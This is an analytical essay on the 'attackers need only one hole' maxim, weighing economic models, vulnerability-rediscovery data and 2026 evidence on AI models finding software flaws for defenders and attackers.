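# The maxim that attackers need only one hole, and the economic case against it

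## What the maxim says and what it assumes

One of the most repeated sayings in computer security is that a defender must close every hole in a system, while an attacker needs to find only one. Practitioners call this the defender's dilemma and often use it to explain why break-ins continue despite heavy spending on security.

Economists who study security accept that one hole can be enough, but they doubt that finding it does much to determine the outcome. The attacker still has to turn the hole into a working exploit, choose a victim worth the effort, break in undetected and profit from the attack. Meanwhile, a single fix from the software's maker can protect every user who installs it. How far the maxim holds affects how to spend a security budget and what to expect from AI systems that search for flaws, whether they work for attackers or defenders.

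### Where the wording comes from

The most famous version of the maxim comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Margaret Thatcher and her Cabinet were staying for their party conference. The explosion killed five people, according to The National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014), but Thatcher survived. In a statement reported by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA warned that "we only have to be lucky once", whereas Thatcher would have to be lucky always.

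Four years later the Conservatives went back to Brighton. Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton* (1988) reported more than 1,500 police officers in the town and a Royal Navy destroyer offshore, and the IRA said it was delighted at the expense. This illustrates the case for the maxim, but the bomber's capture gets less attention. The police caught the man who had hidden the bomb 24 days before it exploded, and he went to prison, as Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reports.

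The problem was familiar in computer security before the maxim appeared there. Early security work followed a routine of "penetrate and patch", in which analysts hunted for flaws and tried to remove them. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr et al., 1994) describes the task as mostly unending, since more flaws kept appearing and some repairs introduced new ones. The maxim had its modern form by November 1996, when the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Why Cryptography is Harder than it Looks* that defenders must guard against every possible flaw, but "an attacker only has to find one". He used nearly the same words in *The Challenge of Cryptography* (1997). Neither essay mentions Brighton, and the two sayings may well have separate origins.

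Schneier's 1996 essay already contained part of the economists' reply. He wrote that encryption cannot stop a thief from going through one person's rubbish but can stop mass harvesting of private data, because nobody can search enough rubbish to find every user of a given drug in the country. *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (1997), the version published in a trade journal, added that criminals are often opportunists and that a system often only has to be more secure than the next one.

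A related maxim in textbooks is the principle of easiest penetration. *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, the opening chapter of Charles and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger's *Security in Computing*, states that planners should expect an intruder to use any available means, which need not be the obvious one or the best defended one. Planners also need to repeat the analysis whenever the system changes, and strengthening one part may send intruders to another.

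Dusko Pavlovic, a computer scientist, called the maxim the "fortification principle" in *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011). He connected it with an imbalance of information in standard security models, which let the attacker probe the system without limit while the system gets no information about the attacker. Pavlovic named the principle to dispute it, arguing that the odds reverse once the attacker is inside and has traces to hide. The maxim is better known as the "defender's dilemma". RAND, a research organisation, published Libicki, Ablon and Webb's *The Defender's Dilemma*, and Zeltser (2024) was still disputing the idea as incorrect and counterproductive in *How to transform the defender's dilemma into the defender's advantage*.

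These versions of the maxim count different things. Schneier counted flaws, and Pavlovic counted routes of attack. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) counts compromised machines within a company, and the IRA counted attempts on somebody's life. The difference is easy to overlook until one tries to put numbers on the maxim.

### The security mindset

The maxim is part of the security mindset, the habit of judging a system by how an intelligent opponent could make it fail. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) introduces this habit with a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier noticed that a stranger could have the company send a tube of live ants to anybody.

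On his account, engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, gave what seems the right answer, which is that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, whereas security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose. A bridge builder can reasonably accept a weakness that only a freak combination of wind and load would expose, but the rarity of that combination is no protection against an opponent who is looking for it and can produce it at will. People with the security mindset therefore find the maxim natural, because they consider the worst case rather than an average over what might happen.

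Designers resist this. The Pfleegers' chapter describes researchers who reported a flaw in a wireless security system to its chief designer, who replied "that would work, but no attacker would try it". The chapter advises readers never to believe such a claim.

Schneier distinguished noticing a hole from deciding how much it matters. In one of his examples, a student in a computer security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. Anyone who knew a customer's name could presumably do the same. Whether the dealership was wrong to be so lax depends on its liability and insurance, which Schneier considered a matter of "domain expertise"; he thought the important thing was to notice. The security mindset helps people notice the weakness, but estimating how many cars will be stolen also requires knowing how easily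 a thief could find out whose car was in for service, arrive before the owner and sell the car.

### The vocabulary, and the stages of an attack

Suppose a house has a heavy metal front door and a kitchen window whose latch does not quite catch. The latch is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a defect that could let someone break the security of the house. An exploit is a working way to use the defect, such as a bent strip of steel and the skill to slip it under the frame.

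Suppose thousands of houses have the same latch, and the latch has a flaw. The flaw is a zero-day while no fix for it exists, often because the manufacturer doesn't know about it. If the manufacturer later sends every customer a replacement latch, that replacement is a patch, and it protects only the households that fit it. Once the flaw becomes public, it can get a numbered entry in a catalogue that anyone can consult, including burglars. For software, such an entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

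The house is also an example of a weakest-link defence, one that is only as strong as its weakest part. A thicker door adds nothing if the window is still as easy to break. Schneier made the same point about locks in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*. A lock with 10 billion possible keys probably makes a home no safer than one with 10,000, because burglars smash a window or kick in the door instead of trying every key. One ring of art thieves in California cut through the walls with a chainsaw.

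To do any harm with the latch, a burglar has to get through five stages:

1. Find the vulnerability, by discovering that this model of latch fails or by reading about it.
2. Weaponise it, so that the trick with the steel strip works quickly and reliably on a real window at night.
3. Choose a victim: a house with that latch, nobody at home and something worth stealing.
4. Get in unnoticed, and stay unnoticed for long enough to find the valuables.
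5. Profit, which means selling the goods for more than the job cost, without leading the police home.

The maxim is about finding a hole and going through it. The main complaint in David Bianco's talk *Five Lies & a Truth* is that the saying covers only the initial point of entry, yet many organisations have built entire security programmes around it. The Pfleegers' chapter comes close to reversing the maxim a few pages after it presents the principle of easiest penetration. It says that an attacker needs method, opportunity and motive, and that a defender who denies any one of them prevents the attack, which means the attacker has to get everything right. The chapter adds that none of the three is easy to deny. Knowledge of common systems is widespread, and many systems are open to the public by design.

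### Three claims in one saying

Schneier's 1996 passage has three sentences, and each makes a different claim. The first, "The odds favor the attacker", is a prediction. The second, that bad guys have more to gain from examining a system than good guys do, is about incentives and costs. The third is the maxim itself, which is a point of logic. People who quote the maxim tend to take all three claims as established together, but each needs separate evidence.

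The maxim's logical claim is that any one hole is enough for an attacker. For a weakest-link defence, this is close to true by definition. Nobody can therefore guarantee a system's security without closing every hole, and, as Schneier observed, no test can prove that there are no flaws left. The claim has no bearing on how long an attacker will take to find a hole or what they will gain from it.

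The cost claim is that attacking is cheaper than defending. In Brighton in 1988, for example, a destroyer and 1,500 police guarded against the mere possibility of another bomb. The best-known argument for software comes from the security engineer Ross Anderson, who calculated how a lone attacker could beat a far richer defender, because the attacker can use any one of a huge number of bugs and the defender has to find that same bug. Whether attack is cheaper in a given case is an empirical question, and the answer can change. The Pfleegers describe bank robbery in the American West as a profitable trade that took a little common sense and perhaps a few days of preparation. Banks later installed alarms and cameras and kept less cash, and the police could arrive in minutes. Bank branches presumably still have weak points, but robbing them became a poor way to make money.

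The prediction is that attackers will usually win. In Dark Reading's *Cyberwarfare*, the security strategist Gadi Evron moved from the logical claim to this prediction within a few paragraphs. He argued that programs always contain bugs, so there are always more vulnerabilities to find, and the only question is how much time or money one is willing to invest. The attacker "needs only ONE vulnerability", he wrote, and with patience and resources "a breach is guaranteed". That conclusion holds only if the attacker has the patience and resources, which he had just said was the open question.

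### From an open route to a breach

A short calculation explains much of the maxim's appeal. Suppose a system has *n* routes by which someone might get in, and each has a probability *p* of being open. A given route is then closed with probability 1 − *p*. If the routes are independent of one another, all of them are closed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is open is

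1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a system has 100 routes in and each is secure with probability 99%, the chance that every one is closed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one hole. With 500 routes, the chance of a hole is above 99%. To bring it down to 5% with 100 routes, the defender would have to cut each route's failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

The 63% is the probability that a hole exists. To read it as the probability of a breach, one has to add several assumptions.

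The maxim assumes that the attacker tries every route. An attacker who gives up after trying ten of the hundred has a just under 10% chance of getting in. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley found the same assumption in the standard threat model, where the defender must block every attack only if the attacker will keep going until he succeeds or runs out of attacks. Herley objected that if this model is applied to two billion internet users, it is hard to explain why everyone isn't hacked every day.

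The maxim also assumes that trying is free. If each try has a 1% chance of working, an attacker seeking profit will try only when the prize is worth more than a hundred times what a try costs. The IRA's version has the same problem. A hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would again give a 63% chance of at least one success, but the Brighton bomb took about two years to plan, so a hundred such plots carried out one after another would take about two centuries.

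The maxim assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty. If each failed attempt instead brings a 5% chance that the defender catches the attacker or shuts him out for good, the chance of getting in by any of the hundred routes falls from 63% to about 17%. In this example, a modest risk of detection on each attempt protects the defender more than a good deal of extra work on securing the routes would.

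The routes must also fail independently. If all hundred windows have the same latch, and there is a 1% chance that the factory made it badly, then the chance of finding a window open is 1%, and if one is open, they all are. Real software falls somewhere between this case and full independence, since programs share components and programmers repeat their mistakes.

Relaxing the assumptions does not always favour the defender. The formula treats *p* as a fixed property of the route, but it depends on who is attacking. A route that is secure against a bored teenager may not be secure against an intelligence agency. Pavlovic made the general point that in security, unlike the rest of engineering, the environment actively works to invalidate the designer's assumptions. The defender also rarely knows *n*. Herley conceded that assuming a finite list of known attacks is generous, because new ones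 keep turning up. So 63% could be far too high for a household that no one has singled out and too low for a defence ministry.

### The dispute in 2025

The disagreement has since appeared in official assessments of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and its advisory panel is drawn from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Its October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), considers whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, and gives an argument for each side. Attackers may be able to cause damage after finding only one critical flaw, while defenders must find and patch all of them to guarantee security. But an attack commonly takes several actions, and each gives defenders a chance to detect it.

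The two sentences are compatible. The words "potentially" and "guarantee" limit the maxim to its logical claim, while the reply concerns how often attacks succeed. The update reports that in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI identified 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The 39% left unpatched rule out a guarantee, but an attacker who needed one particular flaw would more often than not have found it patched. Bengio and colleagues said it was unclear how the balance between attackers and defenders would evolve.

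## Finding flaws, and whether defenders can use up the supply

Few attackers need one particular flaw, though. If any of thousands will do, an attacker who searches a little can still find one that a defender who searches far more has missed. Anderson worked out how large this advantage can be in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

### Anderson's calculation

Anderson imagined that Paddy, who works for the IRA, wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the Army, and his job is to learn of the bugs in its software before Paddy does. Anderson supposed that the software, something large like Windows 2000, has a million bugs, each with a mean time between failures of a billion hours. A tester would therefore need a billion hours on average to run into any particular bug.

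The argument then goes as follows:

1. With a million bugs, each turning up once in a billion hours, a tester runs into some bug about once every 1,000 hours.
2. Paddy has a day job and manages 1,000 hours of testing a year, so he finds one bug a year.
3. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial evaluation laboratories and help from allied governments. That gives him 10 million hours of testing a year, so he finds about 10,000 bugs.
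4. The chance that Brian's 10,000 bugs include Paddy's one is 10,000 in a million, or 1%.

In the printed paper, Brian finds 100,000 bugs in a year and has a 10% chance of finding Paddy's. This seems to be a slip, since the stated rates yield 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The conclusion still holds, because the printed figures overstate Brian's success. Anderson wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian has only about a 10% chance of having found it by then. To be 90% sure of finding a given bug, he would need 2.3 billion hours of testing, or 230 years at his current rate.

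The total number of bugs affects how long Paddy waits for his first one, but not Brian's chance of having found the same bug. Anderson considered the objection that only 1% of bugs may matter for security. Paddy would then need a hundred volunteers, or some trading with other subversives, to find one usable bug a year, but Brian's chance of already knowing about it would still be 1%.

Anderson saw two better ways out. One is a single fix for a whole class of bugs. If half the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might remove them all without anyone having to find them. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, cite reports from Google and Microsoft that memory errors cause roughly 70% of their vulnerabilities. Yet removing 70% of the pool would only lengthen Paddy's wait from one year to a little over three. Existing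 software is also slow to fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, helped build Rust, a programming language that prevents many such errors, but acknowledges in *The zero-days are numbered* that it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

The other solution is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that the big software companies would do this, because a minimal core makes applications harder to write and those companies depend on pleasing application developers.

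### The assumption that testers find different bugs

The calculation depends on a remark Anderson made almost in passing, that "different testers find different bugs". He treated the bugs each tester found as a random draw from the same enormous pool.

Suppose Brian does much better than in the original story and fixes 90% of all the bugs in the system, while Paddy finds ten. If Paddy's ten are a random draw, each has a 10% chance of being one Brian missed. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Even if Brian fixes 99% of the bugs, Paddy has nearly a 10% chance of getting in.

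Now suppose that some bugs are much easier to find than others, and that everybody finds the easy ones first. Brian's 90% are then the easiest 90%. Paddy has searched far less, so his ten are almost certainly among them, and his chance of holding a working bug is close to zero. His real chance is presumably somewhere in between. If Brian has fixed 97% of the sort of bug that Paddy tends to find, for example, Paddy's chance is 26%.

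So the same 90% could leave the defender in serious trouble or nearly safe, depending on how much the two searches overlap. Researchers have tried to measure this by checking whether flaws in old software become scarcer over time and by counting how often two parties find the same flaw.

### Whether old software runs out of flaws

If a product has a vast number of flaws and attackers discover them at random, fixing one hardly changes what they will find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla concluded from this that a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw may do more good by keeping quiet.

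His reasoning compares two kinds of damage. Let *C*priv be the damage that a few attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and *C*pub the damage after an announcement, when every attacker knows and many users have yet to install the fix. Reporting the flaw costs *C*pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if no attacker ever finds the flaw, and *C*priv + *C*pub if one does. If *p* is the probability that an attacker finds it, reporting reduces the expected damage only when

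*p* (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If the private phase does a quarter as much damage as the public one, *p* has to be above 80%. Rescorla made some assumptions that favoured reporting, such as treating every later finder as an attacker. But he also assumed that any remaining flaw was equally likely to be the next one found, and he acknowledged that this works against reporting. If people always found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find a flaw that one researcher kept secret. *Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Schneier's introduction to a set of workshop papers from 2004, summarised his advice as holding unless discovered flaws are significantly correlated. A critic on a mailing list told Rescorla that, in his long experience, they are. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

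Rescorla looked for signs that the supply was running down, which should mean that people find fewer flaws in a product as it ages. He took the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and followed four systems from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant fall in the rate at which people found flaws. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

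This evidence against depletion is weaker than it may appear. The four systems had between 39 and 111 known flaws each, spread over several years. Three of the four fitted trends pointed downwards, but the data were too noisy to distinguish them from a flat line. Rescorla claimed only that he could not rule out a constant rate. His data also gave some reason to doubt that discoveries are independent. In one month, 9 of the 51 new flaws were in a single program, Bugzilla, presumably because somebody had audited it. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* later singled out the assumption of independence as a weakness of this kind of modelling.

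In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed one product more closely. They traced the flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make a point of auditing their code, through 7.5 years and fifteen versions. In the latest version, 61% of the lines predated the first version studied and had not changed since. This old code gave them a nearly fixed pool of flaws to track. The code accounted for 62% of all reported vulnerabilities, and the rate at which people reported new ones in it fell significantly over the period.

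The fall was slow. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite the study's estimate that the median flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment had earlier predicted a quicker decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but he added a note to the paper saying that depletion starts later and runs slower than he had thought. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, has since extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

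The rate of reports could also fall because people lose interest in looking for flaws, as Rescorla pointed out. That seems less likely for OpenBSD, whose developers kept looking, than for an abandoned version of Windows. Defenders can probably use up the flaws in a fixed body of code, but doing so takes many years, so it offers little protection against an attacker like Paddy, who needs only one flaw this year.

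### How often two people find the same flaw

The most direct evidence of what a serious attacker holds comes from a private research group that RAND gave the pseudonym BUSBY. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presented RAND's 2017 analysis of 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016, along with the vulnerabilities behind them, and treated the group as a stand-in for a nation state. The analysts counted a flaw as alive until it became publicly known. They estimated lifetimes using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still living at the end of a study.

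The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter survived for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

The yearly figure of 5.7% falls between Anderson's corrected 1% and his printed 10%, which is fairly close for an invented example. But it comes from comparing one private stock of flaws with public knowledge. Ablon noted that comparing several private stocks with one another would be ideal, since a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret mostly wants to know whether its adversaries have it too.

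Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, measured something different and got higher numbers. They examined serious flaws in the bug records of four widely used products, and included medium-severity flaws only for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, excluding repeat reports from one person and duplicates in which both reports came from Google's automatic testing system.

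| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Earlier estimates of the rediscovery rate had ranged from 1% to 9%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report.

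These rates are probably too low. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries aren't counted. Some projects also fail to record duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL's code for years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The gap between 5.7% and 12.7% is probably because BUSBY's flaws came from skilled people looking for ones that would stay secret, whereas Herr and colleagues studied flaws that finders had reported, often for a reward, in software that many others were searching at the same time. The flaws that matter most to an attacker may well be the ones that the fewest other people find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, are consistent with this: 16.9% of its most severe flaws were reported more than once, compared with 28.1% in the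 next tier down.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers gave one small glimpse of a government's stock when it leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. The leak included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which somebody else had already discovered. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues warned against making much of it because nobody outside the agency knows how large its stock was or how typical those five were.

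### When AI systems do the searching

All these measurements date from when people searched for flaws with help from fuzzers, programs that feed software junk input until it crashes. By 2026 many of the people reporting flaws were using the same few language models, and maintainers noticed duplicate reports almost at once.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Someone had argued earlier in the thread that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to Samba, which lets Linux and Windows machines share files, were arriving more than once, while the invalid reports all seemed to be invalid in different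 ways.

A third is well above the 12.7% of 2017, but duplicates may have risen because the searchers are more alike or because there are more of them. If every flaw in Samba were equally easy to find and the reporters searched independently, they would have to have found a little over half of all the flaws for a third of the reported ones to arrive more than once. If they have found much less than half, they must be converging on the same flaws. Either case is bad for Paddy, who needs a huge pool of flaws and needs to find flaws in it independently of other searchers. However, Bagnall's figure is a rough impression from one project, and convergence on the easy flaws would not show how many hard ones remain.

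Controlled experiments suggest that the overlap is real but uneven. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small JavaScript programs, five times each with identical instructions, and compared their reports with those of Snyk's conventional scanner. The models' findings were much more consistent when the scanner had also reported them: 134 of 158 such findings appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 others appeared in only one.

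Some of the extra reports were mistakes, so the instability is partly noise, which fits Bagnall's remark about invalid reports. But a finding that appears in every run can still be wrong. In one program, all 25 runs reported a database attack against a function that only printed its input and never touched a database. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that was probably genuine and that Snyk's scanner had missed. These programs were tiny, and a large codebase leaves much more room for runs to differ. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) counted 243 distinct findings from ten scans of Pillow, an image-processing library, by an AI-based tool under identical settings. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

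Attackers and defenders may use different models. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software, twice each, on a real production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. The runs found 265 confirmed security problems, only 14.3% of which were found by just one model. An open-source scanner gave every model the same set of suspicious files to start from. This must have raised the overlap somewhat, but attackers can download the scanner too.

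The same experiment also shows how much one defender can miss. Two runs of the most productive combination found 60.4% of the known problems, so a defender who relied on it and fixed everything it found would leave about 40% for somebody with another model. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result from testing whether cheaper models could find flaws that an AI system had previously discovered in heavily reviewed software. The test gave the models the vulnerable files, which made the task easier. Repeated passes found more flaws, and spreading the same number of passes over different models found more still, because the models missed partly different flaws.

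A defender therefore gains a lot from running several models several times. An attacker can do the same but gains less from being thorough, since the attacker isn't trying to find every flaw.

### What overlap does to a fix and to a secret

A fix helps the defender only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. When searches are independent and the pool is enormous, an attacker is unlikely to find any particular flaw, so most of Brian's 10,000 fixes each year are wasted effort. If searches overlap, however, defenders find the flaws that attackers were about to find, so the same number of fixes removes far more of the attackers' options.

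In Rescorla's inequality, this means a larger *p*. At *p* = 0.1, reporting a flaw is justified only if the damage in the private phase would be more than nine times the damage in the public phase, while at *p* = 0.9 it need only be more than a ninth. If rediscovery is certain (*p* = 1), reporting is justified whenever the private phase would cause any damage.

Overlap has the opposite effect for anyone hoarding flaws. If outsiders rediscover 5.7% of a stock each year, a given flaw has about a 75% chance of staying unknown to them for five years. If they rediscover a third each year, the chance drops to 13%. Ablon concluded in 2017, before the recent wave of duplicates, that a large overlap supports disclosing flaws and a small one supports keeping them.

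Anderson had described the temptation to keep flaws secret. An American intelligence agency that reports a Windows flaw protects 250 million Americans, while one that stays silent can spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Its staff also get credit for their successful operations, while their superiors will probably never learn of attacks on Americans through the same flaw. Such attacks become more likely when others find more of the same flaws as the agency, but they don't become more visible to it. The agency could therefore still have an incentive to hoard flaws after the argument for hoarding them no longer holds.

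Overlap also undermines the usual timetable for fixing flaws. A finder usually gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing the details. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, notes that this custom assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. That assumption was safe at RAND's overlap rate of 0.87% in 90 days, but it no longer is, at least for flaws that a language model can find, because duplicate reports now reach the Linux kernel within days.

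### Finite or endless

Mozilla is more hopeful about finding flaws than about rewriting old code. Its developers first searched Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in version 148. They then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 shipped with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla says that "The defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

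Mozilla accepts that attackers have had the advantage because they "only need to find one chink in the armor". It attributes this advantage to the gap between what automatic tools could find and what people could. An attacker could spend months of expensive human effort on one bug that the tools had missed, but a defender could not afford that effort everywhere. A model that can find whatever an elite researcher can closes the gap because it makes every discovery cheap. Mozilla had also seen no bug that an elite researcher could not have found, which counts against the worry that stronger models will keep finding stranger flaws.

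The numbers are weaker support, because the 271 fixes show how many flaws were removed but don't directly measure how many remain. The jump from 22 to 271 could even suggest that many remain, since the second search found twelve times as many flaws in a browser that had just been through the first. The two searches may also have differed in effort as well as in model. A later, stronger search that found almost nothing would be better evidence that defenders can use up the supply.

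By contrast, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos offer a formal proof that software vulnerabilities are infinite. The security researcher Dan Geer had asked whether flaws are sparse, so that each fix makes a real difference, or dense, so that one more fix is "essentially irrelevant to security".

The proof is by construction. The two researchers wrote a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, which begins with eleven known types of flaw. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module containing five more, with slightly different parameters. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws. Each sits in a separate component and needs its own fix, so under the rules of the CVE catalogue each could have its own entry. No finite number is an upper limit, so the set of all possible vulnerabilities is infinite.

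One may object that the two researchers simply built a machine for making flaws. They reply, reasonably, that the proof concerns only whether an infinite set exists, however its members came about. It follows that no finite catalogue of vulnerabilities can ever be complete. But the proof does not show how many flaws there are in any ordinary program. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos acknowledge this and allow that one may be able to find and patch every flaw in a well-engineered piece of software. Mozilla's claim was about a browser of that sort. Neither the proof nor Mozilla's claim settles Geer's question, because an attacker cares about the flaws that a realistic search could find, and there could be few or many of those whether the total is finite or not.

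The Vulnerability Factory does resemble real software in that it keeps adding code. Suppose each release of a program adds 30 flaws, and defenders then find and fix a constant share of all the flaws present before the next release. If they fix half each time, the number left over settles at 30. If they fix nine tenths, it settles at about 3. The supply never runs out, but a thorough search keeps it low. Mozilla's caveat is that if AI systems write so much code that people can no longer understand it, the number of bugs could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

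### More searching on both sides

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand to show what happens when both sides search much more than before.

Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities in a system. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, where the defender means everyone with an interest in getting flaws patched. Each side's finds are a random draw, as in Anderson's story. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has not found. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

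*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

which is the number of flaws the attacker finds times the share that the defender has missed.

Anderson's figures fit into this formula, with a million bugs and a defender who searches 10,000 times as hard as the attacker. In the table, that ratio stays fixed while the effort on both sides increases.

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Expected zero-days |
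|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9 |
| 500,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 900,000 | 90 | 9 |
| 990,000 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first, because the defender has found so few of the flaws that nearly everything the attacker finds is new. More searching starts to help the defender once it has found half the flaws. After that, the attacker keeps finding more, but the defender has already found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to fortifying a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the invader can go around it, as Germany did with France's Maginot Line in 1940. Extending the wall along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

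Anderson's story is the top row of the table. He concluded that attack is simply easier than defence, which was right for the effort he assumed and would have remained right if both sides had searched ten times as hard. His conclusion would fail only if defenders could find most of the flaws. Mozilla now expects that for Firefox, though it was hardly imaginable for Windows 2000.

The model omits much, including the work of turning a flaw into an attack and the time users take to install a patch. It assumes that each extra hour of searching is as productive as the last, that no new flaws arrive and that the two sides' finds are uncorrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns and correlated finds do not change the basic pattern, and that more correlation favours the defender. They suggested in 2019 that highly optimised search tools might find more similar flaws than people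 do, and that data on this would help to settle whether automation favours attackers in the short run. The duplicate reports of 2026 are early data on this, and so far they favour the defender. New flaws matter more than diminishing returns or correlation, because defenders stay past the turning point only if they find flaws faster than developers add them.

The pattern also requires defenders to increase their effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that lag behind in security, points out that attackers gain if they invest and defenders do not, whatever the shape of the curve. In the formula, if the defender finds nothing, the attacker keeps every flaw the attacker finds. Most software has neither the dedicated security team nor the early access to an unreleased model that Mozilla had.

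Defenders can start first, an advantage the model leaves out. A brief from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the same race for randomly scattered flaws and notes that software makers can check for common errors before release. A company that runs the best available search on its code before shipping it can remove the flaws that attackers would have found with the same search on the first day.

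## Turning a flaw into a working attack

Some flaws will survive even the best search before release. An attacker who finds one has finished only the first of an attack's five stages. The second is to weaponise the flaw, which for well-defended software has often taken more skill than finding it.

### Why a flaw is not yet an exploit

The faulty latch on the kitchen window doesn't help the burglar if the window is on the fourth floor or opens only two inches. A trick that works on one window in twenty isn't much better, because somebody will probably hear the failed attempts. The window may also lead into a pantry with a locked inner door, so the burglar would need a second trick to reach the rest of the house.

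A software flaw alone may not be enough for an attack. The attacker has to reach the faulty code from outside, get useful control from it, make the exploit work reliably on other people's machines and, often, combine it with other flaws. A crash shows that a program has a fault, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the program. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses this extra work to explain why high-end exploits stayed expensive after fuzzers had made crashes easy to find.

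Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, break that job into 16 steps. They study V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and group the steps into five tiers:

1. Run the faulty code at all.
2. Make it misbehave, for example by crashing the program.
3. Turn the misbehaviour into controlled reading and writing of memory, while still inside a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a web page's code can touch.
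4. Get past the sandbox and read and write the rest of the program's memory.
5. Take over the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

Even the fifth tier may not give the attacker control of the whole computer, because Chrome has another sandbox around the process that displays the page. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the zero-days that Google saw used in attacks during 2025, mentions several cases in which attackers needed a chain of three or more vulnerabilities to achieve a single objective.

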